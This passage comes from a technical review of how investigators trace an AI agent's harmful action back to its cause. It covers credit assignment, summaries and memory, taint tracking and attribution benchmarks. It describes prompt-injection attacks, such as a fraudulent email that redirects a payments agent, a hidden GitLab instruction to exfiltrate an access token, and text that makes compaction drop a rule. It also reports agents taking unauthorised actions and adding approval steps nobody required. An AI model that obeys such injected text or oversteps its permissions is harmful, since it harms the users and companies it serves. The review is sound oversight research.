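The agent's own steps get credit in the same way. Over a complete run, the intermediate values of V cancel, so the jumps add up to Y − V(h₀), the final outcome minus the starting probability.

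In the version where the agent sometimes phones the supplier, suppose that one run in a hundred contains a fraudulent email and that 4% of the others end in the transfer. The starting probability is then 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.04 ≈ 0.048.

| Event | V afterwards | Jump | Source of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0.048 | | |
| The fraudulent email arrives | 0.800 | +0.752 | Environment |
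| The agent records the account without phoning | 1.000 | +0.200 | Agent |
| Unpaid invoices appear | 1.000 | 0 | Environment |
| The agent makes the transfer | 1.000 | 0 | Agent |

The jumps add up to 0.952, which is 1 − 0.048. The email gets most of the credit, the unchecked decision gets some, and the step that sent the money gets none.

Reveal-in-order scoring also credits each component with a rise in probability, but it uses the probability that the transfer is the agent's next action, which is why the unpaid invoices could receive the largest gain in an earlier version of this example. V is the probability that the agent will make the transfer at any later point. The company always has unpaid invoices, so V already reflects them at the start and does not change when they appear. This removes the main difficulty with applying reveal-in-order scoring to long delays. However, V is harder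 to obtain because it requires either a predictor trained on many runs or many fresh continuations.

As in reveal-in-order scoring, the first of two duplicate messages gets nearly all the credit, even if the agent acted only on the second. When the transfer requires two messages together, the less expected one gets most of the credit.

Credit also depends on how surprising the observation was. If a share p of runs contains the fraudulent email, its credit is (1 − p) × 0.76. For p = 0.01 that is 0.752. If the company is under heavy attack and p = 0.90, V starts at 0.724 and the email's credit falls to 0.076, although the email influences the agent just as much. Investigators can avoid this by comparing the email with a specific neutral message instead of the average message, which gives the email's total effect, 0.76, for any p.

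### Revealing harm and causing it

A jump in V shows that an observation made the harmful action easier to predict, not that it caused the action. Suppose that instead of sending an email, the fraudster changes the account number in the company's supplier database, which the agent will open when it pays the invoices. Early in the run, the agent receives a system log showing that someone edited the supplier's entry overnight, but it ignores that line. At this company such edits have always come from fraudsters, and the agent phones the supplier in 20% of runs, as before.

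V jumps to 0.80 when the log line appears. It stays at 0.80 when the agent later opens the database and reads the false account number, because the predictor already expected the agent to read it. The log line therefore gets nearly all the credit, and the database entry gets none. But without the log line, the agent would still have read the false number and paid the fraudster just as often. Correcting the database entry would have made the agent pay the supplier instead.

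This problem does not arise for the agent's own actions, which explains why credit assignment can work in reinforcement learning. An agent chooses an action from its history and chance alone. Once the history is fixed, nothing hidden in the environment can influence both the choice and the outcome, so

P(transfer | h, a) = P(transfer | h, do(a))

An observation comes from the environment. Hidden facts about the environment, such as an altered database, can determine both what the agent sees now and what it will meet later. In general, therefore,

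P(transfer | h, o) ≠ P(transfer | h, do(o))

For the log line, the left side is 0.80. The right side is the probability of the transfer if investigators insert the line themselves without changing the database, which is no higher than the probability without the line.

Pan and Schölkopf can describe luck as a causal effect because they assume that the state includes everything relevant to the future. A predictor with access to the altered database would start this run at 0.80 and give the log line no credit. Investigators can partly achieve this by giving the predictor information that the agent lacked. Mesnard and colleagues mention training systems that do something similar, for example by using an opponent's private observations in the game StarCraft II. The extra information can cover only hidden facts that were recorded. Investigators can test the log line directly by re-running the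 agent without it but with the same altered database.

A poor predictor makes the opposite mistake. If it does not detect that the email is fraudulent, V will not rise until the agent writes its note or starts entering the new account number, and the credit will go to those steps instead of the email. A jump in V may therefore come before the real cause, when an earlier observation reveals the danger, or after it, when the predictor is slow to detect the danger.

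### Hindsight methods for language agents

Several methods published in 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on each task and compares the rewards. GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit, so a useful step in a failed run gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure.

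Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce HCAPO. After a run ends, they add its final outcome to the model's prompt and compute how probable each recorded action now is, without generating any new text. They divide each action's score by the average for the run:

ρ_t = p_t^H / mean(p^H)

Here p_t^H is the typical probability of the action's tokens given the outcome. The run's average replaces the action's original probability, which is the quantity the theory requires.

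An action can score high under this rule just because it was already the obvious choice before the outcome was known. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) therefore scores each action twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt, and uses the ratio p_t^H / p_t. It then divides this ratio by the run's average, limits extreme values and uses the result to adjust the return assigned to each step.

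Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, do without the second prompt. If an action always leads to the same next state, Bayes' rule reduces the hindsight ratio to Φ(s′) / Φ(s), where Φ is the probability of eventual success from a state, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. They run the agent eight times on each task, merge identical states into a graph, estimate Φ from how the runs ended, and score each step by

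log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

This is the jump in V on a log scale, with success in place of harm. But GraphHCA assumes that each action has a fixed result, which rules out luck. B is therefore zero at every step, and GraphHCA attributes every change to the agent.

All three teams trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

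| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 73.4 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 83.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but their sizes cannot be compared between rows because GRPO's own scores differ by up to ten points between papers. The gains over other methods that score individual steps are smaller. On WebShop, for example, GraphHCA scored 82.4% and the best earlier method scored 82.0%. HCAPO also improved search-based question answering with the same model, averaging 48.3% compared with 47.2% for the strongest alternative.

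### Did anyone check the credit itself?

These results show that the scores help train agents. An overseer would need to know whether the highest-scoring step caused the outcome, but the main experiments in the three papers do not test the scores against known causes.

Tan and colleagues come closest, reporting that HCAPO reduced the share of redundant actions during training and shortened WebShop runs from about 7.8 steps under GRPO to 5.8. But they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is 0.9 or less, so the falling share shows that training raised the scores, which is what it was designed to do. The shorter runs are better evidence that the agent dropped unnecessary steps, though they do not show that the score identified the right ones.

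Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested what each part of RELACE contributes. On WebShop with a smaller model, an established method that compares steps taken from the same state succeeded 73.8% of the time. Weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and the full method gave 79.4%. This supports dividing by the original probability, although the 79.4% figure has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. They also found that the average weight stayed close to 1 during training, but dividing by each run's average almost guarantees that. They state that the scores represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

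More generally, better training is weak evidence of correct credit because an agent can still learn the right behaviour from badly placed credit, only more slowly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any redistribution of the reward within a run leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, as long as the total stays the same. The newer methods also keep GRPO's score for the whole run alongside their step scores, which protects training from errors in the step scores. HCAPO and RELACE also set negative step scores to zero in successful runs, which hides mistakes that the agent recovered from.

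Liu and Li rank methods for attributing an agent's success by the strength of their evidence. They put scores that predict later outcomes at the bottom, methods that trace the flow of information in the middle, and interventions with re-execution at the top. In their view, predictive scores do not establish that a step contributed anything.

An overseer could try adapting RELACE to score observations. A model would compute the probability of the email's text with and without knowing that the transfer took place. By Bayes' rule, with an ideal model, the ratio of these probabilities would equal V after the email divided by V before it. In practice, a prompt describing the transfer would probably include the fraudulent account number, which would make every earlier text containing that number easier to predict. The email and the note would both score highly for that reason alone. Even an ideal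 model would give the log line in the database example a high score, because the ratio measures how well an observation predicts the later action.

### Many episodes or one incident

Credit-assignment methods learn from many comparable runs, but someone investigating a harmful transfer has one run and possibly a few similar ones. RELACE used 16 tasks with eight runs each in every training step, or 25,600 runs over 200 steps. Raposo and colleagues measured the credit in their chain task between 3 million and 10 million training steps.

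*Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning also often has to assign credit from a single run, although it should take into account what might have happened in others. The estimates it uses to do this still come from earlier experience. For example, GraphHCA scores a step by comparing actions taken from the same state, and a state that occurs only once gets a score of zero. The environments in these tests have few enough states that different runs repeatedly reach the same ones, but an office agent's history of emails, documents and tool results may never occur twice.

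Rare outcomes make the problem worse. If one run in 10,000 ends in a fraudulent transfer, a log of 100,000 runs contains about ten examples. A predictor trained on so few may learn to associate fraud with a particular supplier, time of day or style of greeting. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that simple averaging needs infeasibly many samples when the events of interest are rare.

Investigators can create comparable runs by letting the agent continue from different points in the incident. Runs that start after an observation give a direct estimate of V at that point, although a small number of them can produce false jumps, as in any other re-run. Estimating V before the observation requires other messages that the agent might have received instead, which the log does not contain. If the investigators write one neutral message themselves, they are doing an ordinary re-run with a replaced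 observation rather than estimating V before the email. That re-run is the better test of cause.

The methods also need a reliable signal of harm. ALFWorld and WebShop score every run automatically, but a company may not discover a fraudulent payment for weeks, if ever. If the company trains its predictor on the cases its fraud team caught, V becomes the probability that fraud is caught. A message from a supplier that checks its accounts daily would then raise V, because that supplier notices missing payments sooner.

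### Screening large numbers of runs

The methods suit an overseer who has thousands of runs and wants to know where to look. The overseer can choose a target that occurs more often than an actual loss and that software can detect without waiting for a complaint, such as any attempt to pay a changed account without checking it. Suppose 500 of a month's runs contain such an attempt and each has 200 observations. Replacing every observation in turn would require 100,000 experiments, each with several continuations. If a trained predictor selects the three observations with the largest jumps in each run, only 1,500 experiments are needed.

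The selection will miss some causes. In the database example, the false entry produced no jump in V because the log line had already revealed it. The overseer can reduce this risk by also testing any observation that contains a value used in the target action, such as the account number, even if V did not change when that observation arrived.

Jumps in V are more informative across many runs than in one. If V repeatedly rises at messages from the same sender, the company may be under a coordinated attack, and the overseer can confirm this by replacing a sample of those messages. If V rises mostly at the agent's own decisions, such as recording an account without phoning the supplier, changing the agent's instructions is likely to help more than filtering its email.

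Whether an observation causes the danger or only reveals it matters less when the aim is to stop an agent in time. A monitor could calculate V during the run and pause the agent when V passes a threshold. In the database example, it would pause the agent as soon as the log line appeared. The line was a correct warning of a danger it did not cause, and a person could check the supplier's entry before the agent opened it.

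## What happens when the influence passes through notes, summaries and memory?

The investigators of the payments agent could delete or replace the fraudulent email because it was still in the agent's context at the time of the transfer. In a longer run, the agent might have read the email hundreds of steps earlier and kept only one line about it in a summary. No test on the final context would then have led back to the email.

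### How observations leave the context

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on tasks that can produce several hundred thousand tokens per run, more than many models can fit in their context. Agent software makes room through compaction. Usually, when the context is 90% to 95% full, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the history and starts a fresh context from the summary. Some software also clears old tool results, leaving only the tool's name, its arguments and a placeholder. Another variant saves the full history to a file and gives the agent the file's location.

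When the software compacted at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models in these tests averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Each new summary draws on the one before, so the model may rewrite a detail from the start of a run more than a dozen times.

In other systems, a second model manages the agent's memory. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory agent that watches recent steps, saves facts and past attempts, and sometimes inserts a reminder into the acting agent's prompt. The memory agent also keeps private notes on the task's progress. The acting agent never sees these notes, but they can influence which reminders it receives, so a log of the acting agent's prompts would omit part of the causal chain.

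After compaction, the model no longer chooses its action from the full history H_t but from a shorter context C_t:

a_t ~ π_θ( · | C_t ), where C_t = (instructions, latest summary, recent steps)

If the email is not in C_t, its direct effect on the action is zero. A method that scores C_t can find the line in the summary but not the email it came from. Putting the email back before scoring would only measure how the model responds to a context it never had. Investigators therefore need the exact prompt behind each action. That prompt can differ from the log even without compaction, because some models' standard prompt formats remove reasoning from earlier turns.

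### When a summary leaves something out

A summary can also contribute to harm by omitting an instruction. In one of Salle and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

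*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary omitted a user's condition for cleaning up an inbox, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. Removal methods can rank only the text that is present, so they would probably identify the summary's description of the task as the cause. To test whether the omission mattered, investigators have to put the condition back into the summary and check whether the deletions stop.

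If the deletions stop, investigators still need to learn why the summary left the condition out. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that makes compaction delete a legitimate rule. The attacker's text can then lead to a harmful act without mentioning the act. To find that text, investigators would have to replace passages in the old history and have the model write the summary again.

### Do agents follow their reasoning or the record?

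An agent's context may contain both an observation and the agent's reasoning about it, and the two may disagree. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi studied such conflicts with a task in which an agent must archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The first message lists which files are locked. Later messages announce that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent must work this out from the history, which always stays in its prompt.

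Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, targeted locked files less often when they reasoned before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In runs twice as long, it lowered the rate more, from 4.6% to 1.7%.

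Outdated notes could also mislead the agent. In 75 cases, a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when its earlier replies were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With fresh reasoning and the earlier replies, it moved the file in 21.

In another experiment, the researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had each model reason about both versions, then swapped the reasoning. Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, even though the history in the same prompt showed that it was locked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same altered the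 decision in at most two pairs.

An investigator who changed the lock status in such a record but left the reasoning in place would therefore find almost no effect, just as deleting the payments agent's email had almost no effect while the note remained. Editing the key fact inside the reasoning does not solve this. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the reasoning's statements about locks, the agent's decision changed in only one pair, probably because the rest of the reasoning still contained the same plan.

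When the file's lock had changed during the run, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Both are small models from the same developer. An agent working from a summary would have less history to check its reasoning against, so it might follow mistaken reasoning more often, but the experiment did not test this.

### Tracing the influence one link at a time

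When the original observation has left the context, investigators can work backwards:

1. Rebuild the context from which the model chose the target action, and find the component that influenced it most.
2. If that component came from outside, treat it as a candidate source.
3. If the agent wrote it, make the writing of that text the new target action. Rebuild the context the model had at that moment and repeat the search.
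4. Stop at an outside observation, or when no change to the context makes the agent less likely to write the text.

In the payments case, this could lead from the transfer to the summary, then to the note, and then to the email. At each step, the target should be the new account number rather than the whole text. If the target were the whole summary, the top-ranked cause would probably be the software's request to write one.

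If the email can affect the transfer only by putting the new account number into the summary, the effects of the two links multiply:

Total effect = [P(number in summary | email) − P(number in summary | neutral email)] × [P(transfer | number in summary) − P(transfer | number not in summary)]

Suppose the email raises the probability that the summary contains the number from 0.02 to 0.92, and the number's presence raises the probability of the transfer from 0.05 to 0.85. The email then raises the probability of the transfer by 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The formula fails if the email also changes something else in the summary, such as adding a remark that the supplier is reliable, or if the agent saves the number in a file and opens it later.

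Writing a note or summary requires only the model and the saved context, so investigators can test those steps without the live websites or bank accounts that re-running the whole task might require.

### A test with handover summaries

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested the link between a summary and later actions. Agents worked on office and coding tasks with a fixed list of permissions. Partway through, each agent wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued with only that summary and the system prompt. Chu looked for sentences in the summaries that stated permissions or restrictions the record did not support, and replaced them with neutral filler. Chu then restored the environment to the moment of the handover and ran the fresh copy four times with the original summary and four times with the edited one.

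In one set of new tasks, false permissions appeared in only 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. Neutralising them reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120. Replacing other sentences instead resulted in 25 such runs, and giving the successor the full history resulted in none. However, Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and the improvement came entirely from one model on four types of task. In a later set, the number fell from 17 to 11 out of 48, but this could be due to chance.

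Most false permissions came from something the agent had received. Of the 42 cases that Chu traced in new tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn, and 21 followed a comment by someone with no authority to approve.

False restrictions often began instead in the agent's own reasoning. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the experiment, the agent had already linked the action to a need for approval, often as a guess. In nearly all of these tasks, approval was mentioned only in a tool's description and in one vague line of the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced that line with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The new sentence adds a rule of its own, so this does not prove that the old line caused the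 false restrictions. But an overseer would probably have traced these cases to the model's guess and the operator's instructions, rather than to an outside message.

The experiment also shows that deleting a sentence from a summary can fail to reveal the summary's influence. In the main planned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the false restriction and 119 without it. When Chu replaced the restriction with the true permission, the number fell to 43. In many of these cases, the first agent had asked to publish to the wrong place and been refused, which became a general need for approval in the summary. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the name of the right place.

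### How errors build up along the chain

If a method identifies the correct cause at each link 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it traces a five-link chain correctly only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To trace 80% of such chains correctly, it would need to be about 95.6% accurate at each link.

Errors at different links are unlikely to be independent. The figure for the whole chain stays at 80% if the method fails at every link in the same difficult runs, but it can drop to zero if the failures at each link occur in different runs. A mistake at one link can also be harmless, for example if investigators follow the summary instead of the note and both lead back to the email.

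A chain can also lead to a minor cause even when every link is correct. Suppose a line in the summary raises the probability of a transfer by 0.50, while a recent tool result raises it by 0.30. Investigators trace the summary line to its strongest source, which raised the probability of that line by 0.20 because other messages contained the same information. If that source has no other route to the transfer, its total effect is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the investigators have missed the tool result, which had a larger effect. Keeping the top three candidates at each link would reduce this risk, but five links could leave 243 paths to check.

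The best remedy is to replace the candidate source and re-run the agent. The agent then writes new notes and summaries, so a mistake about an intermediate link does not affect the result.

### Recording dependence during the run

Some of this reconstruction would be unnecessary if the agent's software recorded what each step relied on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that logs usually record what each step did but not what it depended on. They describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the call, its result and the decision to allow it. The system added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records identified the component that made each call, but not the full chain of requests behind it.

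Software can record some dependencies automatically. CausalFlow, the repair method by Bonagiri and colleagues described earlier, links each tool response to its call, and each reasoning step to the previous one and to any observations it refers to. But reasoning can depend on an observation without referring to it.

Information-flow tracking, a technique from computer security, goes further by attaching a label to each piece of data that names its source. If ordinary software copies an account number from an email into a payment form, the label travels with the number. Once a language model has read the email, though, anything it writes may depend on it. The cautious rule is to give each output the labels of everything in the model's context:

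labels(output) = all labels on the text in the context

After 200 observations, the transfer and any summary of those observations can each carry up to 200 labels. Security engineers call this buildup label creep. The rule can still support a policy such as blocking payments after the agent has read an untrusted message, but it does not help investigators identify which of the 200 sources led to the transfer.

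*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that passes on only the labels of inputs estimated to have influenced the output. This reduces label creep, but it requires solving the attribution problem at every step. If the method wrongly drops the email's label when the agent writes its note, everything based on the note will also lack that label.

Cai and colleagues' own system, NeuroTaint, examines the log after the run. It looks for exact or partial copies of each source in a sensitive tool call, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with the source replaced by neutral text. NeuroTaint doesn't re-run the agent, so the model's answer is a prediction. The model also considers one source at a time, so it could judge each of two duplicate messages unnecessary.

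The NeuroTaint paper reports a test of the system on 400 scenarios, half of them designed so that outside content reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms. A system that relied mainly on whether a path existed between the source and the action detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved indirect matches in meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. Successive summaries also paraphrase an observation repeatedly. The scenarios' design determined which answers counted as correct, so the test does not show that removing the source would have changed the agent's action.

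### Graphs of what led to what

Dependencies can also form a graph in which different types of link connect the steps. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes links that show influence from links that show support. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without giving any valid reason for it, so investigators looking for a cause need the influence links. The survey covered 71 works and found no benchmark that tested a complete chain of records from source to outcome.

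*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, which builds such a graph to detect prompt injection. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page contains a hidden instruction to create an access token and send it to an attacker. The agent opens the settings and then the tokens page, creates the token, and builds and sends a web request. Each step could be part of legitimate work, so a filter that checks actions separately may miss the attack.

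CausalTrace uses three types of link: data dependency, trust transfer and state enablement. The token's appearance in the web request would presumably be a data dependency, and opening the tokens page, which lets the agent create a token, would be state enablement. The system searches the graph in both directions to recover the attack chain, then checks whether the harm would still have happened if the injected text had been blocked. Mothukuri and Parizi report that this takes little computation, which suggests that the answer comes from the graph rather than from re-running the agent. If so, a missing or mistaken link could make the answer wrong.

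The CausalTrace paper reports that its system outperformed methods that scan content and recovered complete attack chains with "high edge recall", but the abstract gives no figures. Edge recall is the share of true links that the system found. A graph that connected every step to all earlier ones would have perfect recall but be useless for finding a cause, so an overseer also needs to know how many of the reported links were false.

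### Memories that outlast a run

An agent may store an observation in one session and act on it days later. The second session's log then begins with a memory whose source is in the first session's log. NeuroTaint saves a source label with the memory and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text. In tests by Cai and colleagues, NeuroTaint detected seven of ten harmful flows in agents using Mem0, a widely used memory system. This was its lowest count among the 20 frameworks tested.

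Knowing where a memory came from may not explain the harm it led to. *TRACE* (2026) keeps a separate record of whether a later event has made a stored statement out of date. A booking confirmation, for example, can be genuine even though someone has since cancelled the booking. If an agent acts on the confirmation, investigators need to find out why the cancellation never reached the agent's memory. *MemMark* (2026) adds that anyone who can edit a memory may also be able to edit the source information stored with it.

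The agent's software can save every exact prompt, the history behind each summary, and the session and step that produced each memory, so that investigators can trace the agent's actions later. The agent doesn't need access to these copies. When Salle and colleagues told agents where to find their old history, one model's average score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Access would also give an old observation another route back into the context, which investigators would have to trace.

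## How often do the methods find the known cause?

The payments agent's transfer has a known cause because the example is fictional. To measure how often a method is right about real agents, researchers need runs whose causes someone has already identified. Chen and colleagues published a collection of such runs in August 2026, and Liu and colleagues published another in September. More research tests whether models can find the agent's own mistake in a failed run, rather than the observation that caused an action.

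### Labelled causes for 1,351 trajectories

Chen and colleagues took their 1,351 trajectories from three existing test collections. In AgentDojo, agents use tools while attackers hide prompt injections in the data the tools return. Agent3Sigma Stage adds conversations with many turns, and Agent3Sigma Canary gives agents real tools and files that persist between steps. The target action is unsafe in 532 trajectories, a refusal in 410 and an ordinary step in the user's task in 409.

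The labels came largely from language models. For each trajectory, the annotation process identified the target action, then one primary cause, then any attack or execution chain. Software checked that the cause came before the action and that each chain was in order. A model then checked the labels against the definitions, and a model redid any that failed. Chen and colleagues state that people also reviewed the labels, but they do not describe that review or report how often the reviewers agreed.

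Reveal-in-order scoring did no better than a rule that ignores what the record contains and always picks the component immediately before the action. On unsafe actions, that rule would have been right in 189 of the 531 scored cases (36%), compared with 34% for reveal-in-order scoring and 54% for leave-one-out removal. Over all three types of target action, the rule would score 38%, compared with 37% for reveal-in-order scoring and 54% for leave-one-out removal.

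Leave-one-out also loses its lead on unsafe actions in Canary, the collection with real tools, where it found the labelled cause in 37 of 114 cases and reveal-in-order scoring found it in 42. Chen and colleagues do not name the model that computed the probabilities, so the results may reflect the behaviour of a proxy model rather than of the models that acted.

### Causes further back

The next table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first, depending on where the cause was.

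| Target action | Position of the cause | Trajectories | Leave-one-out | Reveal-in-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Immediately before | 189 | 85% | 41% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 342 | 37% | 30% |
| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | 95% | 18% |
| Refusal | Further back | 204 | 45% | 13% |
| Ordinary task step | Immediately before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary task step | Further back | 292 | 12% | 47% |

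For unsafe actions, leave-one-out finds the cause 85% of the time when it comes immediately before the action. This falls to 37% when anything separates them, still well above the 5% expected from a random guess among 20 candidates. Part of the fall may occur because the method tends to give recent components high scores whatever they contain, which would help when the cause is the last component and hurt in every other case. The rate would also fall if intermediate steps repeated the cause's content, as the payments agent's note does. Chen and colleagues did not test the same cause at different distances from the action, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

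The perfect scores for ordinary task steps mean little, because the only other candidate in those 117 cases was usually the system prompt. In the remaining cases, the labelled cause was typically the user's request, and leave-one-out found the labelled cause only 12% of the time, probably because the agent's own steps had restated it.

"Further back" usually means only a few components. The average distance between cause and action is between 2.4 and 3.9 components, depending on the type of target and the collection, and the greatest is 23. The longest trajectory has 97 components, while the longest from AgentDojo has 18. An agent that works through hundreds of tool results and several compactions is well outside this range. The methods score lower on more distant causes than on adjacent ones, so there is reason to expect lower scores on such runs, but not enough evidence to predict how low.

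### Finding the rest of the chain

Chen and colleagues labelled an attack chain in 127 of the unsafe trajectories and an execution chain in 215. In one example, the attack chain is a series of exchanges that build a pretext. A later user message gives the instruction that is the primary cause, and the execution chain is the set of tool calls that then lead the agent to stored credentials. Most chains are short, and the average length is about one and a half components.

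To score a method, the researchers counted how many of a chain's components appeared among the method's top three. The primary cause can also take one of those three places, so a perfect score is sometimes impossible. Averaged over all trajectories with the relevant chain, leave-one-out recovered 77% of execution-chain components but only 23% of attack-chain components. Reveal-in-order scoring recovered 42% of execution-chain components and 37% of attack-chain components, although it found no attack-chain components in AgentDojo.

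The difference fits what leave-one-out measures, because the early steps of an attack work mainly through later steps. An overseer who used only leave-one-out would therefore get a fairly good account of how the agent carried out the harm, but a poor account of how the attacker prepared it.

### Answering an auditor's question

A3Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with exactly one correct source. The agents worked on AgentDojo tasks and simulated customer-service requests. The main results cover 1,041 questions about actions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Across all questions about that model's actions, the typical source is five steps before the action, in a history of 23 steps.

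The researchers' system, which combines the rankings of three small proxy models, named the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the transcript and answered directly, scored 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals, 61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%, overlap. The four types of question also give very different results:

| What the question asks | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
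|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to this? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The last two rows matter most for the payments agent. If auditors ask where the fraudulent account number came from, Claude is the better choice by 31 points. Both approaches almost always find the source of unsafe behaviour, but those questions all come from AgentDojo, where the source is often an injected instruction that looks out of place. A fraudulent email that resembles ordinary business email would be harder to recognise.

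Finding the complete explanation is harder than finding its source. Claude and the proxy system each identified exactly the right set of intermediate steps about 30% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also ran the removal methods with each of the three proxies. Leave-one-out ranked the correct source first 45%, 32% and 34% of the time, ContextCite 42%, 38% and 37%, and reveal-in-order scoring 26%, 0.1% and 7%. With the second proxy, reveal-in-order scoring almost always ranked some other component above the correct source, though the correct source was still in the top three 42% of the time. The system prompt is a likely candidate for that other component, because it comes first and gets credit for everything that makes a tool call plausible at all.

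These scores understate the removal methods in one respect. Unlike the proxy system, they never received the question, so they gave the same ranking regardless of which feature of the action it asked about. The results also depend on the proxy. With the proxy on which leave-one-out scored 45%, Liu and colleagues' own ranking put the correct source first only 38% of the time, although it included that source in its top three more often than leave-one-out did.

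### Models that look for the agent's mistake

Asking a model to read the log is attractive because it doesn't require access to the acting model or working copies of its tools. Most tests of this approach measure whether the model finds the agent's mistake, so a model that named the fraudulent email instead would get no credit.

The standard test is Who&When, which contains 126 failed runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by a hand-built team. In the original 2025 experiments, the best method identified the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time. Newer methods do much better, mainly by tracing how steps depend on one another before selecting one.

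*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, without showing it the agents' intermediate steps, to keep it from adopting their mistaken assumptions. The method then marks steps that depart from this description and works out which of them introduced an error and which passed one on. Finally, it considers, for up to three candidate steps, whether a correction would have made the run succeed.

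*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts from the visible failure and traces the information behind it backwards. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful approach. Without this loop search, its accuracy on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50% to 33%. The table compares these methods with CHIEF, an earlier method that organises the log as a causal graph.

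| Method | Correct step, automatically assembled teams | Correct step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One model reads the whole log at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' proxy method | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| CHIEF | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Reading the log once did worse than guessing on the automatically assembled teams, whose runs are short. EMFA did much better, but it still named the wrong step in half of those runs and in two-thirds of the hand-built team's 58 runs. It got two more of the hand-built team's runs right than CHIEF did.

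Differences between papers are larger than that. Liao and colleagues list 38.0% for FALAT on the automatically assembled teams, while Rafi and colleagues report 46.0% for their best configuration. CHIEF scores 45.6% and 29.3% in Liao and colleagues' table but 37.3% and 17.0% in Rafi and colleagues' tests, which used different underlying models. EMFA's score drops to about 40% on the automatically assembled teams when it uses a model other than GPT-4o for the reading. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

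Liao and colleagues report that EMFA's step accuracy stays relatively strong on the hand-built team's longer logs, which have as many as 130 steps. But they divided the 58 logs into six groups by length, so each group has only 9 to 11 logs, and one more correct answer would raise a group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

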